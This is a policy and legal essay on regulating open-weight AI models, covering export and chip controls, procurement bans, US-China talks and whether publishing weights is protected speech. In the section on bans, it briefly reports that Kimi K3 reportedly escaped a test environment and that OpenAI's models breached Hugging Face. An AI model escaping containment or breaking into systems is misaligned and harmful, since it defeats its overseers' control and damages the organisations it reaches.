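Some cloud companies offer open-weight models as a finished service, so they have the same control over how customers use the models as a closed developer has. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on open models, argues that the firms providing access are often in the best position to act. The duties to monitor use and suspend abusers should therefore apply to these companies even if they haven't modified the model.

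Other cloud companies only rent out chips, and customers install what they like. A regulator could require these companies to check customers' identities and respond to reports of abuse. Requiring them to monitor what customers do would be much more intrusive, since a hospital, for example, may have chosen an open-weight model so that no outsider sees its records.

The largest models are hard to run without a cloud company. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026). At half a byte each, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would take at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting three servers with eight chips each would cost $48 an hour at the price used earlier.

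That is a small order for a cloud company, so a rule that checked only customers who rent thousands of chips for training would miss it. Cloud rules also can't reach people who run smaller models at home. Gomes points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on consumer hardware.

### Businesses that build on foreign models

Governments have the most control over what they buy. On 1 October 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which would bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", with limited exceptions such as security research. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains that the bill also covers software built on these models, so an American company could lose its federal customers because of the model its product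 uses.

Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would set a similar rule for the Defense Department. It names developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and covers models substantially derived from theirs through retraining, merging or distillation. Both texts were still proposals in mid-October.

Software companies would have to pay to replace the model and retest their products. A dishonest supplier could lightly retrain a Chinese model and rename it. A developer could also break the distillation rule by accident, because it may not know which model wrote the text it collected from the web.

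Both proposals also restrict models based on the developer's nationality. That may make sense for protecting government data, but nationality is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. An agency couldn't use a small, harmless Qwen model but could use an American open-weight model that is good at hacking.

MacCarthy's proposal to test every model sold in the United States would avoid this problem. It would put the most pressure on companies that earn money there. Moonshot sells access to its models as well as publishing them, so losing American customers would hurt it. A developer that only gives weights away has no sales to lose. If a developer chose to leave the American market, businesses there would lose models that they increasingly use, according to an Axios report quoted by Zhang (2026) in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*.

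### What export controls can reach

Export controls cover goods, software and technical information that leave a country, as well as technical information shared with a foreign national inside it. An American developer that sends unpublished weights to a company overseas has clearly exported them. It is unsettled whether remote use of a hosted model counts as an export, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay published after the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

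Published weights are hard to control because American export rules generally exclude information that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration controlled the export of weights for certain advanced closed models but left out published weights, as an essay on the forum LessWrong explains. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

Officials could try to remove the exclusion, but developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access without doing much to reduce foreign risks. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* adds that broad controls could push activity into other countries, where officials see less of it. American controls on publication would also do little about a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes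 in China.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a September analysis in Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Two possible chokepoints are model weights before publication and the chips that a foreign developer needs for its next model.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It then imposed a licence requirement, with a presumption of refusal, on seven companies, including Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List*. The stated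 concern was the diversion of chips, not the danger of any model.

Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If every leading Chinese developer lost six months, open models' lag behind closed ones would roughly double, from about three months to six. The lag would grow by only three months, rather than the full six, because Amazon's open-weight Ergo is only about six months behind closed models.

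Those extra months would help defenders. But chip controls slow the development of carefully tested models as much as untested ones, and they don't affect weights that people already have. Companies can also evade the controls by smuggling chips or using larger numbers of weaker ones, according to research that Gomes cites.

### American policy after Kimi K3

American officials considered limits on Chinese open models well before Kimi K3. In summer 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its powers over technology supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped the effort, according to 华侨网's account of reporting by Axios.

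Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea. A White House official accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". By September, more than 230 companies and organisations had backed the industry's letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare.

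Officials had also considered the Entity List, which names foreign companies that can't be supplied with controlled American goods and technology without a licence. Legally, the list restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it, although Axios described a listing as effectively cutting off American access to a company's models. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips and would scare off many American users, but it wouldn't clearly forbid them to download the weights. A supply-chain rule could forbid downloads more directly.

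By 15 October the government had listed no Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou. Anthropic had introduced its own defences, which it said cut the reasoning text that people could extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. White House adviser David Sacks suggested that such measures could reduce the need for government action. These defences may slow Chinese developers, but they don't make a published model safer. The November chip controls came next, and there is no public record of a general American ban on Chinese open-weight models.

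### Whether a ban is useless if copies survive

Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who expects a ban to stop legitimate American companies while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people still get them, and that American law can reach the sites and cloud companies most people would use. Both are right, because a ban would restrict most users but not bad actors abroad.

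| User | Likely response to a ban | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Business with auditors and insurers | Stops using the model | Fewer accidents |
| Researcher or security team | Stops, or asks for an exemption | Fewer tests and defensive tools |
| Unskilled or impulsive abuser | May give up or switch to another model | Some reduction |
| Organised criminals or a foreign intelligence service | Keep a copy or find one abroad | Little or none |

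A ban's effect on ordinary businesses matters because a company can do harm without meaning to. MacCarthy notes that cybersecurity researchers say Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. A ban would keep most companies from giving such a model access to real networks.

A ban does little to stop organised attackers once the weights are public. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download a 1.4-terabyte file in just over three hours and keep it on a portable drive. MacCarthy's comparison with guns is weak because somebody has to manufacture and deliver every gun, while copying a file costs almost nothing. Child abuse images are a closer comparison, since they are also files. Banning them helps even if some copies survive, because every further copy adds to the harm. But if a model can help make a biological weapon, a ban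 that leaves even one copy with an attacker may not prevent the harm.

Defenders would also lose models they use to respond to attacks. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its response after OpenAI's models breached it in July, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). An exemption for security work would preserve this use only if companies could get it before an attack, since they wouldn't have time to apply during one.

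### Agreement with China

The Chinese government could require Moonshot to test a model before publishing it, which no American agency can do directly. China and the United States held the AI talks planned for September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement.

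The U.S. and China agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical on these points and include no duty to test models. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

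Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific commitment Bessent described afterwards was that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. Neither government has publicly committed to making its developers test models or hold back dangerous weights. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

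Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A narrow agreement could require each government to make its own developers run a worst-case test for biological and cyber risks before publishing weights, and to warn the other government about any model that exceeded an agreed threshold. MacCarthy points out that the two countries already cooperate against child abuse networks and scam centres, despite their disputes over technology. China would probably have to extend its filing rules, which don't cover a developer that offers no service to the Chinese public.

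Gomes proposes a more ambitious system, with an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and chips that can prove what they are running. IAEA inspectors can account for nuclear material, but nobody can count the copies of a file, so the comparison with nuclear material suits chips better than model weights. Older chips without this feature would also stay in use for years.

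A narrower agreement would be easier to check for open-weight models than for closed ones. Once Moonshot publishes a model, American and British institutes can download it and run the tests themselves, as they have done with several Chinese models. Chinese institutes can do the same with Ergo. They would probably discover a false report within weeks. That would be too late to recall the weights, but the other government would know not to rely on the next report.

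## Whether publishing weights is protected speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts hold the states to the same limit. *From Gods to Google*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, warns that under current law a challenger could describe nearly every rule on digital technology as a restraint on speech.

Open releases raise the free-speech question more directly than closed ones because posting weights for anyone to copy and study looks much more like publishing than selling access to a model does. A rule about selling access looks like ordinary regulation of a service. If a developer needs an official's approval before posting weights, the rule may be a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, partly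 because a censor can suppress speech without ever proving that it is harmful.

A court would first ask whether publishing weights is speech. If it isn't, almost any reasonable safety rule would survive. If it is speech, but the rule targets what the weights do, the court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the rule serves an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression and doesn't restrict much more speech than that aim requires. A rule aimed at ideas faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

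### The cases on computer code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission under its export rules to publish the program or his paper about it. He sued and won in federal district court, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, also ruled for him. It held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly declined to rule on object code, the version that a computer runs. The panel also objected to the licensing procedure, which let officials delay some applications indefinitely and gave applicants no meaningful review in court.

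*Bernstein* has no legal force today, though other judges still borrow its reasoning. The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government let Bernstein publish before the court could rule (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. The court did not strike down the export rules on encryption, which the government had just relaxed, and sent the case back to the lower court. The decision binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

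In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order to stop distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did and affected expression only incidentally. *Corley* still binds federal courts in New York, so it would guide a challenge there to the state's RAISE Act. It is also the most helpful of these cases for regulators, because under it a developer could lose even if the court accepted that weights are speech.

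### Whether weights resemble code

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights will almost never be anyone's expression, because training software sets the numbers and no human can read them. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive when someone intends to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. A list of a trillion numbers seems to meet neither condition. Rozenshtein compares a toy model's source code, which anyone with basic Python can follow, with its weights, which even a skilled engineer can't interpret by reading.

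Weights may be even further from human expression than object code. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) points out that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, while nobody writes weights by hand. The article makes this argument about copyright and leaves the First Amendment question open.

Supporters of protection reply that scientists share weights to share knowledge. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publication of open models. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, more cautiously told the Commerce Department that it might need to tailor its policies to the First Amendment. Raw seismograph data, like weights, can't be read at a glance, yet it would be odd if the government could freely ban its publication. Rozenshtein answers this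 comparison by saying that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. His answer is convincing for a frontier model that companies download to write software, but weaker for a small model that a university publishes so that others can repeat an experiment, though few such small models would reach a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Another argument relies on the developer's choices during training. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a list of values it wrote, which it calls a constitution. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, compares this with *303 Creative*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's wedding websites as "pure speech" although she sold them. Jess Miers, a law professor quoted in Reason (2026), likewise sees model development as a protected form of editing. The argument would be strong against a law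 that told developers which political opinions a model may express. It is much weaker against a rule on hacking or biological weapons, because such a rule concerns what the model enables people to do, not its values.

Users also have First Amendment rights, and Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate them if it kept people from using a model. The government couldn't, for example, ban the sale of a video game by calling its object code functional. But he wrote in 2024 that most people use models in the cloud and don't need the weights. Cloud access doesn't help a researcher who studies a model's internal workings, or a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers. Users' rights could also matter for Chinese models. A foreign company publishing from abroad generally has no First Amendment rights of its own, but the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster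 General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive foreign political publications.

The argument that weights are functional is the better one for frontier models. It is still untested.

### What courts have said about AI so far

No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still described the question as unclear at the end of October 2026.

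The closest rulings concern model outputs. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The case then settled, according to Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), which argues that many outputs deserve protection. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the judge's reasoning is contrary to law and logic. Even a clear ruling on outputs wouldn't settle whether weights are speech, because a tool such as a printing press can produce protected speech without being speech itself.

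A pending case may come closer to addressing this question. Minnesota passed a law that fines companies up to $500,000 each time they let someone use technology that makes fake nude images of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the dispute has reached the Eighth Circuit, according to *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026). The law covers letting a user "access, download, or use" software for this purpose, so it might apply to downloadable image models as well as hosted services. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, collect criticism of the law as far too broad. The court could base its ruling on that breadth, or on what a company must know before it is liable, without addressing weights.

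Recent Supreme Court decisions give regulators some encouragement. Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026) explains that in 2025 the Court upheld laws on age checks and foreign-owned platforms under intermediate scrutiny, although both laws burdened speech. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* found that almost every justice in an earlier social media case doubted whether the use of AI tools counts as protected speech, at least in that context. But those cases weren't about a duty to get permission before publishing.

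### Safeguards for a licence to publish

Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any system that licenses weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible because if Congress left the protections out and the courts decided that weights were speech, a judge could block the whole system just when officials needed it. Including protections that proved unnecessary would only slow the system somewhat and take up some lawyers' time.

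The best-known model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the law required an exhibitor whose film was rejected to start a court case, prove the film was lawful, and keep it off the screen until the case ended.

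Under *Freedman*, a censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. The government must prove that it may legally suppress the material. Any ban before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo, and the court must decide promptly.

Suppose Laboratory B, the hypothetical open-weight developer, applied on 1 March to publish its model. A statute might give the regulator 30 days to examine the model, until 31 March, and then five days to approve the release or file a case. If the court then had 30 days to rule, the laboratory would have its answer by 5 May. The laboratory would have to submit its test results with the application, but the government would still have to prove that the model exceeded the legal threshold for danger.

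A missed deadline is harder to handle for weights than for films, because automatic approval can't be undone and *Freedman* forbids automatic refusal. The law could require officials who need more time to ask a judge for a short extension before the deadline and explain why. If they didn't ask, the developer could publish.

Some licences don't need all of these protections. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city issuing permits for events in its parks didn't have to follow *Freedman*, because the permit rules didn't depend on what people wanted to say. Such a system still needs clear standards and effective court review. The government could argue that a licence based on a model's ability to hack is also content-neutral. That argument would be harder to make if officials judged the model by reading its answers about chemical weapons, so a cautious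 drafter would include all the protections.

The Center for American Progress takes a similar position because it worries about political abuse. It wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosures, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision.

### How four kinds of rule would fare

| Rule | Effect on publication | Likeliest objection | Legal risk |
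|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None, if a filing takes effect on receipt | The form works as a permit to publish | Low |
| Compelled publication of safety information | None | The state is forcing the company to speak | Low to moderate |
| Mandatory testing | Short delay | Open-ended tests amount to a ban | Low to moderate |
| Licence to publish weights | Forbidden until approved | Prior restraint | High |

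Registration mostly collects business facts, which governments demand from many companies. The legal risk comes from making a current filing a condition of publishing, as the New York law and the FRONTIER Act do. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that people get a permit before going door to door for a cause, even though the village issued the permits freely. That case involved religious and political speakers, some of whom wanted to stay anonymous, so the comparison to a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is loose. Letting the filing take effect on receipt, and punishing lateness with a fine rather than a ban on publishing, would reduce the risk further.

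Duties to publish safety information raise a different problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts fairly readily let the government require businesses to give customers plain facts about a product, but they are stricter about requiring opinions. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) cites *NetChoice v. Bonta* for the point that courts often reject "subjective, editorial, or overly burdensome disclosures". In that 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. California officials could see those assessments only on request, so requiring reports to a regulator instead of the public may not avoid the problem.

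The safety frameworks that state laws require are easier to defend because they describe how a company handles the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, rather than its view of other people's lawful speech. A law can more safely require test results, methods and incident dates than a company's opinion about how much risk society should accept. A developer challenging these laws would probably start with the published risk assessments. Open-weight developers have no special argument against these requirements, because closed developers must publish the same documents.

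Mandatory testing regulates what a company does before it publishes. Salib and colleagues thought that even SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market, should survive a First Amendment challenge. They compared it to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. They would expect a different result if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet.

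How easily a testing law can be defended also depends on which dangers it covers. Testing whether a model can break into a network has little to do with ideas, but testing whether it spreads disinformation would require officials to judge which statements are false or misleading. The American definitions of catastrophic risk leave out disinformation, which makes them easier to defend. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill may be harder to defend because it sets no time limit on the government testing required before release. If weights are speech, that is close to the fault the *Bernstein* panel found in the export rules.

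Licensing the release of weights carries the greatest legal risk. It forbids publication by default, whether the model is safe or dangerous, and lets an official decide before any judge has seen the evidence. Mark and Scher (2025), who work for organisations concerned with severe AI risks, are more optimistic in *Governing AI R&D*. They think courts would probably allow approval rules for model releases, even if the First Amendment applies, because the procedure can include enough safeguards. They expect much more trouble for a law that makes AI research secret, which courts would presume unconstitutional unless the government showed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A licence should therefore cover only the weights and leave the developer free to publish its research paper and, in most cases, its source code.

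An agency shouldn't try to create such a licence on its own. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies claim sweeping powers under vague older statutes. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be more vulnerable in court if it stopped a company from publishing weights, since officials issue such letters without a hearing.

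The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act should be easier to defend than a general licence. It leaves developers free to publish by default, and its trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, is close to the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" test. Its procedure still does not meet the *Freedman* requirements, because the developer would have to start the court case, and the orders could block publication for 135 days before they needed renewal. Congress could fix this for unpublished weights by requiring the Secretary to seek a judge's approval within a few days of any order and to prove the danger in court.
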